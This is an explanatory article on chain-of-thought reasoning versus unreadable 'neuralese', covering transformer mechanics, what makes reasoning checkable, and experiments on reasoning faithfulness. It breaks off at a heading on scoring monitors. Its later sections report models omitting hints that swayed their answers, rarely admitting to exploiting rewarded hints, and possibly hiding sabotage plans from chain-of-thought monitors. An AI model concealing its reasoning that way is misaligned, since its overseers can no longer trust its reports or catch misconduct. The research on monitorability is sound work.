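# Whether AI reasoning should be stated in checkable language or kept in non-verbal internal form

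## How an AI reasons and how it explains itself to people

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to write text, one small piece at a time. To work through a hard problem, it needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results. Most leading models write them out in ordinary sentences before answering, in what *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) calls a "scratchpad". Other designs keep them as lists of numbers that no person can read, and a few draw pictures. AI safety researchers care about the difference because written notes let people see what a model is about to do, and sometimes why. They disagree about how hard developers should try to keep the notes readable, and how much performance to give up for it.

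The form in which a model works is a separate choice from the form in which it reports to the people who use or oversee it, so a rule that sets one does not set the other. The working form is whatever carries a result from one step of the problem to the next. A model can work in numbers and report in words, just as an accountant can add up a column mentally and then explain the total aloud.

### Tokens, layers and notes

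A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the vector at every position in the text, using information from earlier positions. A vector passed between layers is called a hidden state, and one run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. After the top layer, the model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one token. It adds that token to the end of the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text.

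A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential calculations in one forward pass. A chain of thought gets around this limit by having the model write text before it answers and read that text back as input. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to do this by putting a few worked examples before the question. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, writing out the steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Small models did not improve, and some did worse, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

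Writing out steps improved the models' scores only when the steps had meaningful content and came before the answer. To test whether the extra computing time alone explained the gain, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, and the scores fell back to about where they had been without steps. Steps written after the answer did no better.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, results move up through the layers and forward along the text, but never back down to lower layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones again only as a token, so they describe the chain of thought as a working memory. A comparison quoted in *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* likens the model to a person with short-term memory loss, who must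 keep writing thoughts down to know what is going on a few minutes later.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, turned this intuition into theorems about idealised transformers. One of their test problems is whether a series of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another. A transformer that must answer at once cannot solve this for networks of every size, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. A few notes are not enough either: if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the problem stays out of reach, again under a standard conjecture. If it may grow with the square of the length, a transformer can carry out an ordinary search and get the answer. (These are results about ever larger networks. They don't imply that a model needs notes for a small one.)

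### One map in three forms

A very small network is enough to show what the different forms look like. Suppose one-way roads run from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E and E to F. Can one get from A to F? In words, the working might go:

> From A, roads lead to B and C. B leads only to D, and no road leaves D. C leads to E, and E leads to F. So yes, there is a route from A to F through C and E.

On a map, double lines can mark the route:

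```
A ═══> C ═══> E ═══> F
│
└────> B ────> D
```

A model that works in hidden states holds the answer quite differently. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, studied questions of this kind with a method called Coconut, in which vectors take the place of written notes. They proved that a suitably built two-layer transformer can solve such questions if each step's vector blends the vectors of all the places reached so far. On this map that means A alone at the start, then A, B and C, then everything up to E, and after three steps all six places. With one arbitrary choice of vectors for the six places, their formula gives:

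```
after two steps:     0.31   0.18   0.58    0.04   0.72   -0.13
after three steps:   0.24   0.08   0.57   -0.08   0.73    0.24
```

The second list includes F and the first does not, though nobody could tell by looking. Someone who knows F's own vector, here (−0.1, −0.2, 0.1, −0.3, 0.2, 0.9), can find out by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in a list and adding the products. The total is about 0 for the first list and about 0.4 for the second. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained used vectors of 768 numbers and weighted some places more heavily than others, so its lists are much messier than these. Even after decoding, the final list shows only which places are within reach, whereas the sentence and the map also show how to get there.

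Following roads and chaining if-then statements are the same task. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) explains that if a road from A to C is read as "if A, then C", a route from A to F becomes a deduction of F from A. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses a closely related task as a basic test of reasoning and notes that a model can verify a connection in its chain of thought by finding a short path.

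### Working form and reporting form in real systems

Google's PaLM, one of the models that Wei and colleagues prompted, wrote a single text that served as both its reasoning and its explanation to the user. Later reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, write these notes first and then a separate answer for the user. Both may be in plain English, but Korbak and colleagues explain that developers reward the model for its final answer and typically do not grade the notes directly. The notes may therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intent to misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, does not recommend that companies publish the notes, on the grounds that public exposure would push developers to clean them up and make them less useful as evidence. On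 this view, a company can keep the model's reasoning in words for its own monitors while showing users something else.

Coconut reasons in hidden states before giving its answer in words. At each reasoning step, it feeds the last hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of picking a token, as an ordinary model would. After a set number of these steps, a special marker ends the reasoning and the model outputs the name of a place. Given the map above and a choice between F and an unconnected town G, it should output "F". That answer is correct, but it doesn't include the route or explain how the model ruled out G.

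A report can also be a picture. Zhu and colleagues made an attention map to see what their model was doing. The map is a grid whose shading shows how strongly each position in the text drew on every other. In their example, the marker that closes each road's entry drew almost entirely on the two places the road joins. The model never used this map, but other models do use pictures as working notes, for instance by redrawing a maze after each move. Those models may still give the final answer in words.

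### Legibility, faithfulness and capability

Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow a piece of reasoning. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects the computation that produced the answer. An explanation can have either without the other.

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) gives an example of faithfulness without legibility. Two simulated cars must cross a junction without seeing each other, and they coordinate by exchanging vectors. The vectors are faithful in the sense that the cars rely on them to avoid a collision, but a person who intercepts one can't tell what it means. A slide by Andreas and colleagues shows such a message as a block of six numbers, including 2.3 and −1.2, beside a proposed translation, "all clear".

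Translation can produce the opposite fault. In another example from the paper, a listener must pull one lever for a large shape and another for a small one, and knows only the words "few" and "many", which describe a shape's number of sides. The speaker wants to describe a large hexagon. The only few-sided shape in the game is large, while one of the many-sided shapes is small, so only "few" is certain to make the listener pull the right lever. But a hexagon counts as many-sided, so the listener understands the message and acts correctly, yet ends up with a false belief about the shape. Andreas and colleagues therefore chose to translate messages by matching what they lead the listener to believe rather than do.

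The same fault can occur when a model explains its own answer. In the test where Wei and colleagues had the model answer before giving its reasoning, the written steps could not have produced the answer, however sensible they looked. Similarly, a model might answer "yes" to the map question merely because most such questions in its training had that answer, and then write "A, C, E, F". Every road in that explanation exists and the conclusion is right, so it would pass any check against the map, but it would be a false account of how the model reached its answer. That matters to someone trying to predict what the model will do on the next map, though not to a reader who only wants to reach F.

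Requiring a system to reason in checkable language can limit its capability, meaning the range and difficulty of the problems it can solve. Written notes help a model that would otherwise have to answer at once, but picking a token discards most of what the hidden state contained. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a two-layer model reasoning in vectors solved nearly all the network problems, while a model of the same size using written notes solved about 75%, where guessing would give 50%. The models were small and the task was artificial. *What is neuralese?*, a September 2026 essay that opposes reasoning in vectors, argues that nobody had yet really demonstrated the promised benefits.

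### How the question arose

The word "neuralese" comes from a 2017 paper by Andreas and colleagues, where it meant messages between separate programs. People now use it mostly for a single model's unreadable notes to itself, as opposed to the readable notes that chain-of-thought prompting made common in 2022. Developers first prompted models to write readable notes, then began training them to do it well. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that made its researchers confident they could scale up such training. The first reasoning models reached the public in 2024, and Coconut, a method for unreadable reasoning, appeared the same year.

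In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, urged developers to track how well people can monitor chains of thought, and warned that new architectures could end such monitoring. In September 2026 The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the article reported that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more in hidden states before it has to write anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra must still write out much of its reasoning. In November Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in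 *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, concluded from two proxies they admit are imperfect that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

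## What makes a statement, a diagram or a proof checkable

Reasoning is checkable if someone other than its author can test whether its steps are right, which takes more than being able to follow them. Sentences are usually easier to check than pictures, which is one reason to want AI systems to reason in words. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because some English sentences are hard to check and logicians have designed diagrams that a computer can check.

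### What sentences offer a checker

The earlier map has roads from A to B and C, from B to D, from C to E and from E to F. The sentence "C leads to E" is either true or false, and a reader can find out which by looking at the map. Someone who doubts it can write down its denial, "C does not lead to E", so both sides know exactly what they disagree about. "No road leaves D" rules out every road from D, including roads to places nobody has thought of. A critic can quote a sentence word for word, which makes it hard for the author to change the claim afterwards. A reader can also test an argument one sentence at a time. If it includes "D leads to F", the reader can reject that step and keep the rest.

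"Not", "either-or" and "every" are hard to express in an ordinary picture. If a map shows no road from D to F, there may be no such road, or the mapmaker may have left out minor roads. A traveller who knows that a road from B goes to D or to E, but not which, can say so in one sentence. On a map, the traveller has to draw either one road, which may be the wrong one, or both, which would mean that both exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001) gives the example of "it is either raining or not raining", which nobody could draw or photograph. Philosophers have discussed the problem with "every" for centuries. *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2008) points out that any triangle a person draws is acute, right-angled or obtuse. It is therefore unclear how one figure could prove something about all triangles.

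### Three grades of checking

The least demanding check is to read a text and judge whether it seems plausible. This is quick and catches contradictions and obvious mistakes, but it doesn't establish that each step is true or follows from the earlier ones. Language models are good at writing text that passes this check. For instance, the small models that Wei and colleagues prompted wrote fluent but illogical steps.

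Step-by-step checking requires more work from the reader and more detail in the text. To check the route A, C, E, F, a reader looks up each road and makes sure that it starts where the last one ended. Developers can train models to write solutions that suit this kind of checking. The reader may still overlook an assumption. For two thousand years mathematicians treated Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook, as a model of rigour, yet some of its steps depend on looking at the figure. To cut a line in half, Euclid builds an equilateral triangle on it, splits the top angle with a second line, and says that the original line is cut in half at point *d*. Avigad and colleagues observe that only the figure shows that *d* is where the two lines cross; the text never explains this. Most readers supply the missing detail without noticing, which does no harm here.

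The strictest check is done by a program. Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which people, or AI systems, write definitions, a statement and its proof in a formal notation. Lean tests whether every step follows by its rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. In Lean, the road map and the route from A to F can look like this:

```
inductive Place
  | A | B | C | D | E | F

open Place

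inductive Road : Place → Place → Prop
  | ab : Road A B
  | ac : Road A C
  | bd : Road B D
  | ce : Road C E
  | ef : Road E F

inductive Route : Place → Place → Prop
  | one  {x y : Place}   : Road x y → Route x y
  | more {x y z : Place} : Road x y → Route y z → Route x z

theorem a_to_f : Route A F :=
  Route.more Road.ac (Route.more Road.ce (Route.one Road.ef))
```

The middle part lists the five roads and defines a route as either a single road or a road followed by another route. The last line is the proof, which goes from A to C, then to E, then to F. If someone changes `Road.ce` to `Road.bd`, Lean rejects the proof, because a road that starts at B cannot follow one that ends at C.

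Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the definitions mistakenly let every road run backwards as well as forwards. Lean would then accept a proof that a route leads from F to A. The proof would be correct for those definitions but not for the original map. Similarly, in Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. Somebody therefore has to compare the definitions and the theorem's statement with the original question, but can skip the proof, which is often far longer.

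An accepted proof also doesn't show how the model found the answer. The model could have guessed that a route exists, run an ordinary search program to find one, and translated the result into Lean. It could also have worked in sentences or in hidden states, since Lean receives only the finished proof. A formal proof is therefore a way to report a result, and it suits a user who wants to know whether a theorem is true, because that user need not read or trust the model's reasoning. A formal proof is little help to someone monitoring a model for signs of cheating. It also works only for questions that can be stated formally, and nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary or a kind reply.

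### Same information, different amounts of work

A list of five roads and a map of them contain the same facts, yet most people would find a route faster on the map. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) explains such differences by distinguishing informational from computational equivalence. Two displays are informationally equivalent if a person can infer the same things from both. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other.

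One of Larkin and Simon's examples is a pulley problem. A rope runs over pulley A, with a small weight on its left end and a large weight on its right. Pulley A hangs from the left end of a second rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling. Pulley C is attached to the top of the large weight and helps hold it up. The task is to find how many times heavier the large weight is than the small one if everything balances. Everyone they watched work on the problem drew a sketch.

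If the small weight is 1, the first rope pulls with a force of 1 on each side of pulley A, so pulley A carries 2. The second rope then pulls with a force of 2 along its whole length. Two stretches of it hold up pulley C with a total force of 4, and the first rope adds 1, so the large weight is 5. On a sketch, each step involves parts that touch, so the solver can follow the ropes. In a list of sentences, the facts for one step may be far apart, so the solver has to search the list each time.

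Drawing can also show facts that a description leaves unstated. When a line crosses two parallel lines, it makes eight angles. A geometry problem may mention none of them, but a drawing shows all eight and which ones match. Readers need skill to use a diagram, though. A chess expert sees at a glance that a column of the board is clear, while a beginner sees separate empty squares, and physics students who have never learned to reason from diagrams get little out of drawing them. A diagram's layout also may not suit the problem. Larkin and Simon warn that every diagram makes some inferences easy, but "nothing ensures that these inferences must be useful".

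The logician Atsushi Shimojima has studied how diagrams both help and harm reasoning. In *Semantic Properties of Diagrams and Their Cognitive Potentials*, Shimojima (2015) uses the term "free ride" for a fact that appears in a diagram without anyone having put it there. For example, in the diagrams of the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, each circle stands for a class of things, and a circle inside another shows that all members of the inner class belong to the outer one. Someone who draws the circle for spaniels inside the one for dogs, and the circle for dogs inside the one for mammals, has also drawn spaniels inside mammals. Someone given the first two facts as sentences needs a further step to conclude that all spaniels are mammals.

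Shimojima calls the harm "over-specificity", because a person often cannot draw what is known without also drawing something that is not known. For example, if no A is B and some C is A, then some C is not B. To draw the two premises, Euler had to choose how the circle for C relates to the circle for B, which the premises leave open, so he made three separate drawings. The logician John Venn complained in 1881 that such circles show how classes are actually related and cannot show our "imperfect knowledge" of that relation.

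Sometimes the unwanted detail looks like a free ride. If four people each belong to a different three of four clubs, any three clubs have a member in common, but nobody belongs to all four. No drawing with Euler's circles, however careful, can show this. If every three of four circles overlap in some area, a theorem of geometry guarantees an area where all four overlap, so a reader would wrongly conclude that someone belongs to every club. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this kind of example to Oliver Lemon and Ian Pratt.

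### A proof that all triangles are isosceles

An isosceles triangle has two equal sides. A well-known false proof concludes that every triangle is isosceles, and its error comes in through the figure. Seoane (2022), in *Una falacia geométrica*, attributes it to the mathematician W. W. Rouse Ball, and Futility Closet's *More Geometry Trouble* (2009) reproduces a version by Lewis Carroll. With the letters slightly changed, the version in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *All triangles are isosceles* goes as follows for a triangle ABC:

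1. Draw the line that halves the angle at A, and the line that crosses BC at its midpoint at right angles. Unless the triangle is plainly isosceles already, the two lines meet at a single point P, which the figure places inside the triangle.
2. From P, draw a line at right angles to AB, meeting it at G, and another at right angles to AC, meeting it at H.
3. Triangles APG and APH have the same angles and share the side AP, so they are the same size. Hence AG = AH and PG = PH.
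4. P lies on the line through the midpoint of BC, so it is equally far from B and C. Hence PB = PC.
5. The right-angled triangles PGB and PHC now have two pairs of equal sides, so the third pair is equal too. Hence GB = HC.
6. AB is AG plus GB, and AC is AH plus HC. These sums are equal, so AB = AC.

A triangle with a right angle at A, AB = 6 and AC = 8 shows the error. In an accurate drawing, P lies outside the triangle, beyond BC, and is 7 from each of the lines through AB and AC. G and H are both 7 from A, so G is 1 beyond B and H is 1 short of C. The equalities in steps 3 to 5 all hold, since AG = AH = 7 and GB = HC = 1. But AB = AG − GB = 6, while AC = AH + HC = 8.

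So step 6 assumes without proof that G lies between A and B and that H lies between A and C. UC Riverside's *The isosceles triangle fallacy* explains that exactly one of these is true when AB and AC are unequal. Redrawing the figure with P outside the triangle and both G and H beyond the ends of their sides doesn't expose the mistake, because both sums become subtractions and the sides still come out equal.

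Experts disagree about what kind of mistake this is. According to Seoane, the mathematician Ya. S. Dubnov thought the proof covers some cases of how the points can be arranged but omits the one in which it fails. The philosopher Ken Manders replied that there are no cases to list, because the instructions fix where every point goes. He thought the figure is simply wrong and should be drawn more accurately. That works for the triangle with sides of 6 and 8, but if the sides measure 79 and 80 millimetres, G lies only half a millimetre beyond B, about the width of a pencil line. Checking by accurate drawing fails for triangles that are nearly isosceles, so Dubnov's demand for a proof that covers every arrangement seems safer.

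### Diagrams that come with rules

One response is not to count any figure as part of a proof. The philosopher Leibniz took this view around 1700, writing that "it is not the figures which furnish the proof with geometers", and by the end of the nineteenth century most mathematicians agreed. Manders challenged this view by looking at what Euclid takes from the figures. Euclid uses them only for features that a slightly careless drawing would still show correctly, such as which point lies between two others or which angle contains another. When he claims that two lengths or angles are equal, he always gives an argument in the text. This restraint helps explain why readers of Euclid so rarely disagreed about whether a proof was correct.

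However, the false proof obeys the same restriction. "G lies between A and B" is the kind of feature Euclid reads from figures, and every equality in the proof has its own argument. We need a further rule to distinguish what the instructions guarantee from what happens to appear in one drawing.

Avigad and colleagues built a formal system, called E, that supplies such a rule. They explain the need for it with a drawing of a cross. One line passes through two points, *a* and *b*. Points *c* and *d* lie on opposite sides of it, and a second line through them crosses the first at *e*. Point *e* must lie between *c* and *d*, because they are on opposite sides of the first line. In a typical drawing *e* also lies between *a* and *b*, but the instructions don't require this, since the second line could cross the first one anywhere. If one rotates the cross by a quarter turn and swaps the labels,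 the picture looks the same, though the lines have exchanged roles. So nobody can tell from the picture alone which of its features hold in general.

In E, therefore, "the diagram" means only the facts that the instructions guarantee, together with their direct consequences under a fixed list of rules. One rule is that if *b* lies between *a* and *c*, and *d* lies between *a* and *b*, then *d* lies between *a* and *c*. Avigad and colleagues proved that the system is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. So no proof in E can establish that G always lies between A and B and H between A and C, because that is false for most triangles. They also outlined how to build a program that checks proofs in E. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning*, the time needed to decide whether a diagram step follows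 directly grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it stays manageable.

E records each fact from a figure as a short formula, such as "between(*a*, *b*, *c*)", and applies its rules to the formulas, so a defender of words could fairly object that it isn't really a system of diagrams. Other systems keep the drawings. In John Mumma's system, a proof contains figures on a grid, and separate rules determine which of their features a reader may use. Nathaniel Miller's system requires a new figure for every arrangement that a step could produce, as Dubnov suggested. This can generate more cases than a person can comfortably work through, but a computer program can produce them.

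Sun-Joo Shin's 1994 work on Venn diagrams answers the objection most directly, because the steps of its proofs are diagrams. The circles always overlap in every possible way, so their layout doesn't show how the classes are related. Shading marks an area as empty, which expresses "not". An "x" marks an area with at least one member, and a line between two x's means one area or the other has a member, which expresses "or".

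Euler's problem now needs only one drawing. Shading the area where A and B overlap marks it as empty, which shows that no A is B. Two x's joined by a line where C and A overlap, one inside B and one outside it, show that some C is A. The x inside B is in the shaded area, so it can be erased. The other x is inside C and outside B, so some C is not B.

Slides from Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology define a proof in this system as a sequence of diagrams, each of which is either a premise or the result of applying a rule to earlier diagrams. A reader or a program can check such a proof one diagram at a time, as with a proof in sentences. Shin proved that the rules are sound and complete. Complete means that they can be used to derive every conclusion that follows from the premises and that the diagrams can express. The fuller version of the system can express anything that can be stated in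 the part of logic that deals with properties, such as being red, but not with relations, such as one line being longer than another.

This precision makes diagrams less easy to read. A reader can see without training that one circle is inside another, but has to learn what shading and linked x's mean. The American logician Charles Peirce, who invented the linking line, admitted that the resulting diagrams were very complex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the history from Euler to Shin as a trade-off between how much a diagram can express and how visually clear it is.

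A form of reasoning is checkable when it has explicit rules for what its marks mean and which steps are allowed. Shin's diagrams and Lean's formulas have such rules, but a sketch on a napkin and most of the pictures that AI models draw while working on a problem do not.

### A test case: ambiguous English

Some English sentences are uncheckable, as we would expect if checking depends on explicit rules. An example is "Every road out of A does not lead to F", said of the map with roads from A to B and to C. It may mean that none of A's roads leads to F, which is false because one can go through C and E. It may also mean that not all of them do, which is true because the road to B ends at D. A reader with the map and plenty of time still cannot mark the sentence right or wrong without choosing a meaning. Someone translating it into Lean would also have to choose, since the two meanings need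 different formulas. A chain of thought full of such sentences could seem plausible and yet be impossible to check step by step.

English does have an advantage over a sketch because people can use English to clarify an English sentence. The author or reader can replace the sentence with "At least one road out of A does not lead to F" and test that. People can't clarify a sketch in a comparable way by drawing more, and even Shin had to use words and symbols to state what the shading and the x's mean. So ordinary prose is easier to check than a napkin sketch and harder to check than a formal proof, and how checkable it is depends on how carefully the author writes.

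## Chain of thought: what the written steps show and what they leave out

A chain of thought can pass a step-by-step check and still mislead readers about how the model reached its answer, for instance when the model answers the map question out of habit and then writes down a real route. To predict the model's next answer, a reader therefore has to find out whether this one depended on the written steps. Many researchers assume it did. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

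### Steps the answer needs and reasons added afterwards

A model that cannot multiply 347 by 86 in one forward pass can write 347 × 6 = 2,082 and 347 × 80 = 27,760, then read both numbers back and add them to get 29,842. The answer depends on the text, so changing 2,082 to 2,092 before the model adds should raise the answer by ten. If the same model has to reason in writing before naming the capital of France, its hidden states probably hold "Paris" before it writes a word, and it would give that answer after almost any text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) calls such reasoning post-hoc, meaning that the model produces it after the conclusion is already certain.

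Text that the answer depends on is more informative than a post-hoc justification, which only has to sound reasonable, because it has to contain something the computation used. Still, Lanham and colleagues note that a post-hoc justification may happen to be accurate, and that text the answer depends on may be unfaithful in other ways.

A model is more likely to need written steps on a long task, because a calculation with more consecutive steps than its layers can perform must pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from propensity, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Propensity is the weaker basis for monitoring, since a model might stop doing so if it detected that it was being monitored. Relying on necessity can also fail, because a model might write out only the harmless part of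 a plan and work out the rest in its hidden states, and some dangerous actions may take little reasoning.

### Cutting, editing and rewording the text

Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by interfering with that reasoning. Their main model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and wrote about four sentences before answering each multiple-choice question. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. The written reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

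In another test, they added mistakes to the model's written reasoning. One AQuA question says that 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and that 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When they changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model got 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead. This test ranked the sets of questions in almost the same order as the first.

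Two further tests checked whether the text helped in ways other than through its meaning. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not raise accuracy, as Wei and colleagues had also found. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model was not storing useful information in its choice of words.

A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, but the answers depended on the written reasoning more than they did for any other question set except AQuA. Apparently, the written steps led to wrong answers about as often as to right ones.

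Larger models depended less on their written steps on most of the tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that dependence peaked at 13 billion parameters in a family of models from 810 million to 175 billion. The paper also questions what the measure captures. A model that already knows the answer will give the same one with or without the written steps, so low dependence may only mean that the model found the questions easy.

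Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied difficulty directly, using small models. They changed one step in a correct solution, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, gave these results:

| Questions | Correct answers before any edit | Edited runs that ended in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
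| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (harder reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of edit. Jia and Mu changed numbers and operators on GSM8K but claims on the other two sets, which could have explained the pattern. To test this, they also made numerical edits to the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, and 64.5% of those runs went wrong.

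A model that does not follow an error planted in its written reasoning may not need the text, or it may have noticed the mistake. Jia and Mu had an AI judge separate the two cases, but the share it labelled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions. A small DeepSeek model trained specifically to reason followed fewer errors overall, perhaps because it checks its work. The test therefore gives solid evidence that a model depends on its text when it follows the error, but much weaker evidence of independence when it doesn't.

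Jia and Mu's conclusion that the text "carries no signal" for a monitor on easy tasks goes further than their experiment supports. A model may write accurate steps even when it doesn't need them, and testing whether it does requires a different kind of experiment.

### Planting a hint

In this test, the researcher changes the question rather than the model's text. The model answers the question once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues used an early version in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar cases that differed in some biasing feature. The feature changed the models'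 answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it.

Turpin and colleagues studied models prompted to reason step by step. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested models trained to reason. It added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured an option. Another was code, supposedly from the grading program, that accepted only that option. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing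 so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and collected 10,276 runs in which a hint had changed the answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its earlier score. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed. Under a second way of classifying the same texts, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68% to 99%. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how the hint was worded and what counted as an acknowledgement. Every model left out some hints under either rule, but these numbers don't measure how often models do so in ordinary use.

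The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those in which the model was told it had chosen the same option before. This suggests that a monitor reading the written steps would detect rule-breaking more reliably than subtler influences.

Young also searched for keywords related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword does not prove that the model admitted the hint influenced it, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought can still see information that a user who reads only the answer cannot.

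Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily false. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the texts unfaithful. They then tested those texts another way, by making the model forget one written step and checking whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

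The models also answered each question many times. When the hint came from a professor, Gemma-3-4B had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. When the hint was in data attached to the question, or consisted of black squares beside an option, extra attempts made little difference. The first result suggests that some omissions are due to chance, but this doesn't help a monitor much, because the monitor has to judge the one text the model wrote.

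A chain of thought can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write three arguments for option C, which might then lead it to choose C. The model would pass a test that edits the text to see whether the answer changes, because the answer depends on the text, but it would fail a test of whether the text acknowledges the hint, because the text leaves out why the model looked for arguments for C.

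### When the hint takes work to understand

The hints in these experiments are very simple. A model can process "the answer is A" in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, an August 2025 reply from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports on experiments in which models had to work the hint out.

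METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess. It kept only problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to small puzzles. One was a fake record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR estimated how well each model could solve each clue without writing out any reasoning. The three clues it reused from Anthropic were trivial for every model.

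METR then judged the texts by two standards. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepts a text that shows every major step of working it out. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that in a dream it had to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The text fails the strict standard because the dream is made up, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows how the model got 23. Models did not reliably meet the strict standard even on hard clues, but METR found only three plausible failures of the relaxed standard in 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not use without written reasoning.

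It also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had really solved the problem. o3 flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and accepted 96.2% of those that didn't. Even when the clue was trivial, it flagged about 99% of the runs that used one. This is good evidence that the text carries some signal even on easy tasks. If a model fails to derive an answer and then suddenly produces the right one, the text shows that it didn't solve the problem, whether or not it mentions a clue.

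Models usually ignored the clues, so METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make them pay attention. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. The results held up under modest attempts to get the models to hide their reasoning. But using a clue in a mathematics problem is only a stand-in for planning sabotage, and a model might have a stronger incentive to hide a sabotage plan.

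### How researchers score a monitor

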